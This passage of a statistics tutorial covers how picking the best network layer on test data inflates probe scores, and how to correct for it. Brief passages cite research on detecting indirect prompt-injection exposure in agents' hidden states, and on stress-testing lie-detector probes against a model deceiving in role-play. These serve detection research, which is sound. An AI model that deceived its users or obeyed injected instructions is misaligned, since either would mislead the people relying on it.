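# Statistical pitfalls in comparing probe and dependence scores across the layers of a neural network

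## What does a peak in a layer-wise curve claim?

A layer-wise curve plots a score against depth in a neural network. The score measures how well a simple method can read some labelled property of the input, such as the sentiment of a review, from the network's internal state at each layer. These curves often rise to a peak and then fall. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use the peak to argue about where a network represents the property. Engineers use it to choose which layer's output to feed to another system. Both uses assume that the peak reflects a property of the network and would appear again in a fresh measurement.

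### Layers, activations and probes

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The length of that vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to several dozen of them. Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens and a feedforward part transforms each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that

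h(l) = h(l−1) + u(l),

where h(l) is a token's vector after layer l and u(l) is everything that layer l added. This running vector is the residual stream, and the numbers in it for a given input are the activations at that layer. Because each layer only adds an update, neighbouring layers usually hold rather similar vectors, which matters a good deal for the statistics.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression model, usually linear, that a researcher trains on one layer's activations to predict a label. For a yes/no label, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant but leaves the network unchanged.

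Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on a cut-off, such as counting an output of 0.5 or more as "yes". AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two positive examples 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative examples 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing. But the positive example has the higher output in three of the four positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A layer can therefore look useless by accuracy and decent by AUROC.

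Some researchers skip the classifier and compute a dependence score, which measures how strongly activations vary with labels or with another set of activations. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is high when pairs of examples with similar activations also tend to have similar labels. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is HSIC rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label.

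### Making the curve

A careful researcher splits the labelled examples into three sets, then fits the probe on the training set, uses the validation set to make choices such as how strongly to penalise large weights or which layer to use, and computes the final score on the test set. That score is a fair estimate only if nobody has used the test set to choose anything.

The rest is routine:

1. Run every example through the frozen network and save the activations after each layer.
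2. Reduce each example to a single vector per layer, for instance by averaging over its tokens.
3. Standardise each coordinate: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, taking both from the training set.
4. Fit the probe on the training set and score it on the test set.
5. Do the same at every layer and plot the scores against depth.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on broadly this plan, over 15 image models and 9 language models. They probed the residual stream and seven intermediate points inside each layer. They call the gain from the best location an "oracle" gain, because finding that location requires trying them all and looking at the test scores. Many layer sweeps have a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the highest point on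 the plot is also an oracle score, even if it isn't labelled as one.

### A published peak

The best-known recent claim of this kind comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They scored the output of every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection that includes classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which read text from left to right; BERT, which reads in both directions at once; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They found that "in nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperforms the final layer", with an average absolute improvement of between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often near the middle of the network. Their explanation is that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet compressed away useful content, while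 the last layer can become too specialised to the task the model was trained on.

An earlier paper on three models, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had reported a gain of at least 2% from selecting the best-performing intermediate layer. In his conference talk on *Layer by Layer*, Skean said the finding led him and his colleagues to recommend testing layers between 20% and 70% of depth. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which studies how well language models match brain recordings, repeats the 16% figure alongside middle-layer peaks in brain data.

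Skean and colleagues scored the layers of seven kinds of vision model on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose until the last layers in every model except AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. They concluded that training a model to predict the next piece of its input produces the middle-layer peak.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, disputed that conclusion. They pointed out that ImageNet was part of the vision models' training data, so the test was easy. They took an ordinary vision transformer with 86 million parameters and no next-patch training, and probed it on 11 other image datasets. On the datasets they judged furthest from the training data, the last layers did worse than the middle ones. After they fine-tuned the model by training it further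 on each dataset's labels, the last layer did best.

That is good evidence that a middle-layer peak does not require next-patch training, but weaker evidence that distance from the training data is the cause. They had no direct measure of that distance and ordered the datasets by how well the fine-tuned model performed, which could just as well reflect difficulty. Fine-tuning also trains the end of the network to separate the same classes that the probe looks for, so we would expect the last layer to score best. In their larger study, Odonnat and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained probes on clean photographs and scored them on corrupted copies, and the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. But this varies the gap between the probe's training and test images, which is not quite the same as distance from the model's training data.

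### Four claims in one picture

People read at least four different things off curves like these, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

The height claim is about how high the peak is, for example that the best layer scores 0.74 or beats the last layer by 2%. The location claim is about which layer is best, for example layer 17. The onset claim is about where a property first becomes readable, and researchers make it to find the depth at which a model has computed something. The middle-over-last claim compares the middle layers with the final layer.

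Any of these claims can hold when another does not. Suppose the true curve stays at exactly 0.70 from layer 12 to layer 28 and then drops to 0.64 at the last layer. The middle layers beat the last one, but no single layer is best, and a paper that names layer 17 is reporting chance variation in its test set. Onset also depends on the size of the dataset. More examples can make a fainter signal detectable, so the first readable layer tends to move earlier as the dataset grows, even though the network has not changed.

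Published peaks vary in depth, so "the middle" describes their location only loosely. In the larger study by Odonnat and colleagues, the best depth on 24 multilingual classification tasks was around 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 (measured at the second normalisation step inside each layer, which usually gave better scores than the residual stream). *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which also scored layers on MTEB, found that peaks typically fell in the last few layers, though not consistently at the final one.

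The wording of the middle-over-last claim also needs care, because "some intermediate layer outperforms the final layer" compares the final layer with the best of all the others. Suppose a network has 32 equally good layers, each equally likely to score highest on a given task by chance. The final layer then comes first on about one task in 32, and some earlier layer beats it on the other 97%. So some earlier layer would win on "nearly every task" even if the true curve were flat. The size of the gap supports Skean and colleagues, as does their averaging over 32 tasks, which removes much of the luck in any one task. Chance can hardly explain a gap of 16%, but it could more easily explain a gap of 2% between the best of many layers and the last one.

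Choosing the middle layer before looking at the scores gives a cleaner comparison. The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues comes close, reporting the residual stream at 60% of depth for every language model. Compared with the last layer, scores at that depth changed by −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points, with gains for eight of the nine models and an average gain of about half a point. This still slightly favours the middle layer, because they settled on 60% after seeing where the curves peaked. Results varied far more by task. Scores improved on 15 of the 24 tasks, and the changes ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 8.9. Every sentiment task improved, while the biggest losses came on a set of Italian legal cases and on sorting tweets by topic.

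These models are newer and mostly much larger than the ones in *Layer by Layer*, and the tasks differ too, so the half-point difference does not refute the earlier figures. It does suggest that, in the residual stream, middle layers outperform the last layer for only some properties.

### Truth, bias and noise

To ask whether a peak is real, it helps to write the plotted score at layer l as a sum of three parts:

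plotted score(l) = true score(l) + bias(l) + noise(l).

The true score is what the same procedure would give with unlimited data, and the true scores of all layers make up the true curve. Noise is the part of a measured score's error that changes when the researcher repeats the experiment with fresh examples, and it averages to zero over many repetitions. Bias is the gap between the true score and the average score from many experiments of the same limited size, and it need not be the same at every layer.

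A concrete case gives a feel for the noise. Take a language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, roughly the shape of a model with 8 billion parameters. A researcher probes it for a yes/no property, with equally many examples of each answer, and scores each layer on 200 test items. Accuracy comes out near 0.70, or 140 items right. Another 200 items would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation: the standard deviation of the score over imaginary repeated draws of the test set. For an accuracy p on n independent items it is

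√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/200) ≈ 0.032.

So each point on the curve has a standard error of about three percentage points, or six to seven test items, and a 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.64 to 0.76. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,100 test items. The formula covers only the variation that comes from which items are in the test set. Training the probe on different examples would add some more, and the scoring method can too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* describes clustering curves that jump from layer to layer because the algorithm assigns each text to exactly one group, so a few texts switching groups can move the score.

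However, all 32 layers are scored on the same 200 items, and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. This can make the difference between two layers' scores more precise than either score alone. It can also raise the scores of several neighbouring layers together, producing a smooth hump that looks like a real peak.

A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if there were no signal. With no signal, the probe in this example would be guessing, and its accuracy would be around 0.50. A score of 0.70 on 200 items would then have a p-value well below one in a million. A score of 0.565, or 113 items right, has a p-value of about 0.04. A researcher who tested only one layer would report that score as a finding, under the common convention that a p-value below 0.05 counts as one.

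But with 32 layers, noise can mislead the researcher in two ways. If they pick the layer with the highest score, they tend to pick one whose noise happened to be positive, so its score will on average overstate what the layer can do (selection inflation). If they test every layer and report whichever ones pass, each layer without a signal adds another chance of a false alarm. This is especially bad for onset claims, because one false alarm in an early layer is enough to move the onset. Fresh data helps with both problems, because a layer that did well by luck has no special tendency to do well again.

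Averaging over repeated experiments reduces noise but does not remove bias. Suppose layers 10 and 24 of the example model both have a true accuracy of 0.72, and the researcher has only a modest number of training examples. A probe trained on few examples is less accurate than one trained on unlimited data, and the shortfall can be larger where the activations vary over more directions, because the probe has more weights to estimate. Suppose the shortfall is 0.02 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 24. If the researcher repeats the experiment a thousand times, drawing the same number of new examples each time, and averages the results, the noise shrinks to about 0.001. The averaged curve still has a false peak at layer 10, with an accuracy of 0.70 there and 0.67 at layer 24, and error bars too small to see.

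Larger training sets would shrink that gap, but more repetitions at the same size would only make it look more certain. Dependence scores can err in the opposite direction, because a small sample can inflate them, and by more at some layers than at others. The length of the activation vectors and how unevenly they spread across directions also change with depth, and either can distort a curve in the same repeatable way. A small error bar doesn't rule out any of these errors, because it measures only the noise.

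## How much does choosing the best layer on test data inflate its score?

In the running example, each of the 32 layers has a score with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Suppose every layer has a true accuracy of 0.70. Under a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how far above 0.70 the highest score will be on average.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Let σ be the standard error of each layer's score, L the number of layers, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two layers. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and that ρ is the same for every pair. Each layer's noise then splits into a part that all the layers share and a part of its own:

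noise(l) = σ × (√ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × z(l)).

Here c is a single random draw shared by all layers, which might be high because the test set happens to contain easy items. Each z(l) is a separate draw for layer l. All the draws are independent and come from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The shared part moves the whole curve up or down, so it doesn't affect which layer comes first, and over many test sets it averages to zero. The winner is the layer with the largest z(l). So

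expected inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(L),

where m(L) is the average value of the largest of L standard normal draws. For 32 layers m(L) is about 2.07. If the layers' errors were independent, the inflation would be 0.032 × 2.07, or about 6.7 points, and the flat curve at 0.70 would have an average peak near 0.77. At ρ = 0.9 the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.32 and the inflation falls to 2.1 points.

A researcher can roughly estimate ρ from the saved predictions. On a yes/no property, two probes give different answers exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If two equally accurate probes differ on a share d of n test items, then σ√(1 − ρ) equals √(d/(2n)). In the running example, a correlation of 0.9 means that two layers' probes disagree on about 8 of the 200 items. If they disagree on 20, the inflation is 3.3 points.

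In real networks, neighbouring layers are more strongly correlated than distant ones. Using the lowest correlation between any two layers in the formula gives an upper limit on the inflation, and using the highest gives a lower limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that middle layers outperform the last one. Selection doesn't inflate the last layer's score, because that layer wasn't chosen for scoring high. If every layer has the same true score and ρ = 0.9, the best layer will still beat the last by an average of 2.1 points on a test set this small. That gap is as large as the 2% at the bottom of the range that Skean and colleagues reported.

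Averaging over tasks reduces this inflation only if it is done before the layer is chosen. Averaging the curves from 32 tasks and then picking one layer for all of them reduces the noise that affects the choice. Picking the best layer separately for each task and then averaging the 32 winning scores keeps all of the inflation, because each of those scores is biased upwards.

Inflation is greatest when the true curve is flat. Suppose one layer really is better than 31 equal others, again at ρ = 0.9. If it is five points better, it scores highest about 99% of the time, and its score is hardly inflated because it would have been chosen with almost any test set. If it is two points better, the luckiest of the others has a roughly even chance of outscoring it, and the highest score is still about 1.6 points too high on average. The correction should therefore be small for a tall, isolated peak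 and nearly as large as for a flat curve at the top of a broad plateau.

### More layers, more chances

The multiplier m(L) grows with the number of layers, so choosing the best layer on test data inflates a deep model's score more than a shallow model's. The table applies the formula to the running example with different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | m(L) | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, ρ = 0.9 |
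|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 32 | 2.07 | 6.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 80 | 2.43 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 256 | 2.83 | 9.2 points | 2.9 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of layers. At ρ = 0.9, an 80-layer model gains 0.8 points over a 12-layer model with the same true accuracy. But in a study of how readability changes with model size, this spurious gain could be mistaken for a real trend because it always favours the bigger model. The last row applies to a sweep like the one by Odonnat and colleagues on a 32-layer model, with eight locations tried in each layer.

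An easy precaution is to give every model the same number of candidate layers. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) at first probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from, then switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. The scores are still inflated after this change, and correcting that needs a different remedy.

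### Models of brain recordings

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much test-set selection adds to scores in practice. EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG foundation model is a network trained on many such recordings so that others can reuse it. Jeon and colleagues probed five public models and one of their own.

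The study tested six models on three datasets that did not overlap with the models' training data. In APAVA, the probe has to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. In BCI IV 2a and Lee2019, it has to tell which movement a person is imagining. The study tested each model both as trained and as a random twin with the same architecture but random weights. This gives 36 cells, one for each combination of model, version and dataset.

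In each cell they fitted a logistic-regression probe at every internal stage of the network, picked the stage with the best validation score, and scored that stage on the test set. They also recorded the highest test score of any stage, to see how much choosing the stage on the test set would have raised the score.

Choosing the best layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst cell. In ten cells it made no difference. In nine cells, the best intermediate layer scored above the output when chosen on the test set, but more than 0.01 below it when chosen on validation data. For LuMamba, one of the public models, the intermediate layer's score minus the output's on APAVA went from +0.006 to −0.139.

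In 11 cells, five of them for untrained networks, the chosen stage still beat the output by more than 0.01. The largest gap, 0.202, was for their own model on Lee2019, where an early stage did well and later stages lost the signal. The same network with random weights had nearly the same curve, with a gap of 0.183. The peak therefore survived a fair choice of stage, but it came from the architecture and had little to do with training.

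However, the average of 0.034 is an imperfect estimate of selection inflation. Jeon and colleagues define their penalty as the highest test score minus the test score of the validation-chosen stage. The highest score can't be lower than any other score on the same test set, so neither the penalty nor its average can be negative.

It also mixes two effects. Write a for the stage with the highest test score and v for the stage that validation picked. Then

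penalty = [score(a) − true(a)] + [true(a) − true(v)] − [score(v) − true(v)].

The term for stage a is the selection inflation. The difference true(a) − true(v) is the true score lost if validation picked a worse stage. The last bracket is the chance error on the test set at stage v, which averages to zero when the validation and test data are independent. With an infinitely large test set, there would be no inflation, but the penalty would still be positive whenever validation picked the wrong stage.

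Splitting the average by dataset suggests that both effects matter. The mean penalty over the 12 cells for each dataset, calculated from the published values, is 0.075 on APAVA (159 five-second test windows), 0.016 on BCI IV 2a (1,152 windows) and 0.011 on Lee2019 (2,600 windows). The APAVA windows come from four people, and windows from one person resemble each other, so they hold less information than 159 independent windows would. With so few people, validation can also easily pick a stage that doesn't suit those in the test set. APAVA accounts for five of the nine vanished gaps and about three quarters of the total penalty.

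### A smaller effect in language models

Acharya and colleagues found much less inflation. They probed 16 language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. For each of 11 tasks, they split about 800 examples into three groups, or folds, with no word in more than one. They trained a probe on two folds and tested it on the third, using each fold as the test set once. For each test fold, they chose the layer by its scores on the other two.

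Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy out of the 12 would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Before running the analysis, the researchers had promised to restate their earlier results if the average excess passed 0.03 and grew clearly with model depth, but neither happened.

Test size explains much of the contrast. For 12 layers, 800 items, an accuracy of 0.70 and ρ = 0.9, the formula gives an inflation of 0.8 points, well inside the range they measured. The way they split the data also matters. Their folds are random draws from one list of English words, so a layer that does well on two folds will probably do well on the third, whereas a layer that works for one group of patients may not work for the next four.

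The two studies also disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The EEG penalties on the two larger datasets, 0.016 and 0.011, fall within the range for the spelling tasks. I don't expect any single figure to apply to a new study, but inflation of a point or two is plausible with about a thousand test items, and several points with about two hundred.

The smaller estimate also has a weakness, because Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for each test fold using scores from probes trained partly on that fold. They acknowledge this but did not run the stricter version.

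### Choosing the layer on other data

The direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another (held-out selection). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, choosing among 32 layers using only scores computed within the training data.

Choosing a layer by its test score can inflate that score, even if no probe was trained on the test set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in its input. For each model, it reports the layer with the highest AUROC on a test set that was not used to fit the probes. Because that test set was used to choose the layer, the reported score may still be inflated. The paper acknowledges this, calling the figure a "descriptive maximum"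 and recommending a separate labelled set for choosing a layer to use in practice.

Choosing the layer on held-out data leaves fewer examples for the final score. If the researcher in the running example uses 100 of the 200 test items to choose the layer and the other 100 to score it, the standard error of the final score rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points. Cross-validation, the rotation of folds described above, makes better use of a small dataset because it tests on every example. But if a researcher compares 32 layers by cross-validation and reports the best layer's score from that same comparison, the score is inflated in the same way.

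Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large this inflation can be. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features each, mimicking gene activity measurements, with no real difference between the two classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier and recorded the lowest cross-validation error for each. It was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one kind and in 38% for the other. Guessing by coin flip on 40 samples would give an error below 30% only about 0.3% of the time. Cross-validation errors are not fully independent, which may explain some of the excess, but hardly all of it.

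Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts the whole selection procedure inside another round of cross-validation. For a layer sweep it works like this:

1. Divide the examples into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation at every layer and pick the layer with the best average score.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
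4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside in turn, choosing the layer afresh each time, and average the five scores.

With five inner folds and 32 layers, this takes 800 probe fits for the selection and five more for the scores, which is usually practical with a linear probe and saved activations. In simulations by Varma and Simon, the nested estimate came very close to the error on independent data. The idea is older than their paper. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

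Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, add that a noisy selection score can lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated reported score. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. Choosing among 32 layers leaves far less room for this kind of overfitting than tuning continuous settings, as they did. Their rule still applies, so the researcher has to repeat the selection every time they fit the model to a new sample.

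A nested score measures the whole procedure of picking the best layer and then probing it, and the procedure may pick different layers in different outer folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested selection on 444 programming tasks with 50 random outer splits. The procedure picked layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the remaining 21. The average score fairly summarizes the procedure, but it is not the score of layer 30. How well data can identify the best layer is a separate problem.

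### Taking the earliest good layer

Some researchers avoid the highest-scoring layer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They wanted a probe trained on Alice's prompts to find the correct answer in Bob's. Probes on middle layers tended to transfer better than probes on late layers, and early layers held little signal.

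So they used the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5).

Both AUROCs come from validation data, and AUROC_max is the highest of any layer. Guessing scores 0.5, so the rule picks the first layer whose margin above 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. If every layer scores below 0.5, none qualifies and the rule picks the middle layer.

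Selection doesn't inflate the reported score here because Mallen and colleagues choose the layer on validation data. The 95% threshold doesn't prevent inflation, since applying the same rule to test scores would still favour layers with lucky scores. The threshold also gives little protection against noise when the signal is weak. With a best AUROC of 0.70, it allows a shortfall of only 0.01, and with a couple of hundred validation items, chance can easily decide which layer reaches the threshold first.

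### When validation picks badly

Selecting a layer on held-out data makes the final score fair for that layer, but it can't guarantee a good or stable choice. Jeon and colleagues compared LUNA, a public EEG model, with a randomly initialized copy on APAVA. The trained model was ahead by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another, because validation scores were nearly tied and the runs selected different stages. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that training barely helped, or that it helped a lot, depending on the run. Repeating the selection over several splits would at least expose the instability.

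A more serious failure occurs when the validation data resemble the training data but the test data do not. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect when a language model says something false. In their main test, Llama 3.3 70B gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones while playing a character such as a flat-earther. For each probe, they held back part of its training data and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on that part, taking the earliest if several tied.

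For most probes this gave a middle layer, but for two it gave layers 4 and 5. The probe at layer 4 was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The instruction's wording reveals the label, so an early layer can probably separate the examples without any information about truth. On the role-play answers, that probe had an AUROC of 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22.

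A rule that favours early layers doesn't help here, because if layer 4 already has the highest validation score, the earliest informative layer is layer 4 or an earlier one. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layer 22 for these two probes using a separate set of deceptive role-play, which resembled the final test but was not part of it.

However, the better-matched validation data helped only one of the two probes. The other was built from the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?". Its selected layer changed from 5 to 36, and its AUROC on the role-play answers fell from 0.470, close to guessing, to 0.196. A score that far below 0.5 means that the layer separated true answers from false ones, but the probe ranked them in the wrong order.

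## Can the data say which layer is best?

The layer where a score peaks is an estimate, like the score itself, and can change with a new test set. In the code-correctness study described above, the chosen layer often changed from one split of the data to the next. To claim that one layer is best, a researcher has to show that it beats every other layer by more than chance would explain, which takes more data than most layer sweeps have.

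### Comparing two layers on the same items

Suppose a researcher scores two layers on the same 2,000 test items. Layer A has an accuracy of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.803 to 0.837, and layer B has an accuracy of 0.80, with an interval from 0.782 to 0.818. The overlap between these intervals doesn't by itself mean that the data can't separate the layers.

But each interval includes the noise that the two layers share, which cancels in the difference. Only the items on which the layers disagree affect the difference. Say that A alone is right on 120 items and B alone on 80. On the other 1,800, both are right or both are wrong. If the layers were equally good, the 200 disagreements would split about evenly, like coin flips. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would then be about 0.005, so this result is fairly strong evidence that A is better.

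Let d be the share of items on which the two layers disagree, δ the difference in accuracy, and n the number of items. The standard error of the paired difference is

√((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.10 − 0.0004)/2,000) ≈ 0.007.

The difference is therefore 2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, large enough to make A's lead look like noise.

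Intervals that don't overlap show a difference between two layers that the researcher named in advance, but if the intervals overlap, the researcher needs the paired comparison to tell whether the layers differ. AUROC isn't a simple average over items, so for that score the researcher can use a paired bootstrap, which involves drawing items with replacement many times, recomputing both layers' AUROC on each draw, and looking at the spread of the difference. Both methods require the researcher to save every layer's output for every item, because the per-layer averages are not enough.

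### How many items does it take?

The same formula gives the number of test items needed to detect a difference of a given size:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²)/δ².

z₁ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If two layers score 0.82 and 0.80 and disagree on 10% of items, detecting the difference takes 7.84 × 249, or about 1,950 items. If they disagree on only 4%, about 780 items are enough.

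In a 32-layer model, the researcher compares the top-scoring layer with 31 others. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must fall below 0.05/31. This raises z₁ to 3.15 and the number of items required to about 4,000. Correcting for 31 comparisons is enough even though the researcher picks the top-scoring layer after seeing the scores. A wrong layer can be declared best only if it scores significantly higher than the layer that is truly best, and only 31 layers could do that.

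With 4,000 items, a test of the best layer against any one other layer has 80% power, but the best layer passes all 31 such tests only about one time in five. This assumes that the other layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and that any two layers disagree on 10% of items. Raising the chance of passing all 31 tests to 80% takes roughly 7,000 items. With the 200 items of the running example, even a single comparison without correction for multiple testing needs a true gap of about six points to have 80% power.

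All these figures assume independent items, and repeating the cross-validation with new random seeds doesn't add any. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their whole probing pipeline on pure noise and tested whether the score was better than guessing. When they treated five seeds as five independent replications, the test gave a false positive in 22% to 32% of valid runs instead of the intended 5%. The same mistake would make a difference between two layers look more certain than it is.

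### Flat tops

In published results, scores often vary so little near the best layer that the exact choice of layer makes little practical difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, decided in advance to probe three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters at about 44% of their depth. They then checked this choice by probing at ten depths for three properties: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model can answer a factual question correctly. In all nine combinations of model and property, the AUROC at their chosen layer was within 0.006 of the AUROC at the best layer, and the two layers' 95% intervals overlapped.

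Because the gap is small, an engineer loses almost nothing by using the layer at 44%. The overlap between the intervals is much less informative, because they are unpaired. For truthfulness in Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen layer 14 scored 0.961 (0.954 to 0.969) and layer 16 scored 0.966 (0.959 to 0.973). If the two layers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the gap would be about three standard errors and layer 16 would probably be better. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be little more than one standard error. Sadeghi and Becker can't tell which correlation is closer to the truth, since their sweep stored no per-example scores for truthfulness or sentiment. They also note that the truthfulness answers come in groups of about seven per question, which makes their intervals too narrow. A paired bootstrap would therefore need to draw whole questions instead of single answers.

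Calling a layer "best" requires stating the purpose, because layers with equal probe scores can still differ in other ways. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output. In Qwen, layers 14 and 20 both had a probe AUROC of 0.961 for truthfulness. But pushing the activations towards "true" by 10% of their length raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer, relative to that of the best wrong answer, by 0.600 at layer 14 and only 0.121 at layer 20.

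A curve can also be flat because the test is too easy. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", the AUROC was close to 1 at every depth. But cases with a score of 1 can still differ widely. At the single layer they used to compare models, the distance between the two groups of activations, measured in units of the spread within each group, ranged from about 8 to 40, although the AUROC was 1.000 in every case.

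When only 30% of the sentences carried a marker, the curves were no longer flat. The last layer was never the best, and in five of the eight combinations the best was layer 1 or 2. This fits a signal carried by individual words and is a counterexample to the rule that middle layers are best. The best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points. With 300 sentences, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about three points, so selection inflation alone could produce a gap of about 1.5 points if the layers' errors correlated at 0.9. Chance could therefore explain the smallest gaps, but probably not the largest.

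### Testing every pair of layers

Paired tests can also compare all layers with each other. Yang, He and colleagues used brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026). They predicted activity in 416 brain regions from each of the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT. A layer's score for a region was the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

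Here the paired units are participants instead of test items. For each region and each pair of layers, Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between the two layers' scores across participants. If the layers are interchangeable, each participant's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. So they randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times and counted how often the average was as large as the real one.

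For most pairs of layers, they found no significant difference in most regions. They corrected for testing 416 regions by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. They describe no correction for comparing 198 layer pairs, 66 in each of three languages. If no two layers differed anywhere, we would expect up to about ten of the 198 comparisons to give a false positive in at least one region.

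A further correction would only remove significant results, so it can't undermine the finding that most comparisons show no difference. It could undermine the exception in Mandarin, where layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a few regions. The several pairs of layers that show this pattern are not independent confirmations, because neighbouring layers share much of their noise. A lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that the layers are equal, especially with only 28 to 49 participants per language.

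### Why bootstrapping the best layer misleads

A simpler approach is to resample the test items with replacement a thousand times and report the share of resamples in which each layer scores highest. If layer 17 scores highest in 80% of them, that doesn't by itself justify 80% confidence that layer 17 is best.

Every bootstrap draw comes from the same observed data, including the luck that put layer 17 ahead. If two layers have the same true score, one will still lead in the observed data by chance, and the bootstrap adds noise around that lead instead of around zero. The share of draws in which that layer scores higher is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. It averages 75% and exceeds 95% in one dataset out of ten. More data doesn't help, because the chance lead and the bootstrap noise shrink at the same rate.

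Yang and colleagues ran a bootstrap of this kind over participants. The bootstrap favoured the layer that had scored highest in the original data in 88.5% to 92.1% of brain regions, depending on the language. They took this as a sign that the preferred layers were highly reproducible. But the bootstrap tends to favour the original winner even when the layers are tied, so high agreement is weak evidence of a real preference. Comparing separate groups of participants would be a better check. How stable a region's preferred layer was in one language was almost uncorrelated with how stable it was in another (0.001 to 0.022), although those groups also differed in language and in the translation they heard.

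A paired bootstrap is still valid for comparing two layers chosen in advance, because the difference between their scores changes smoothly as the items change, whereas which layer scores best can change abruptly.

### A set of layers that could be best

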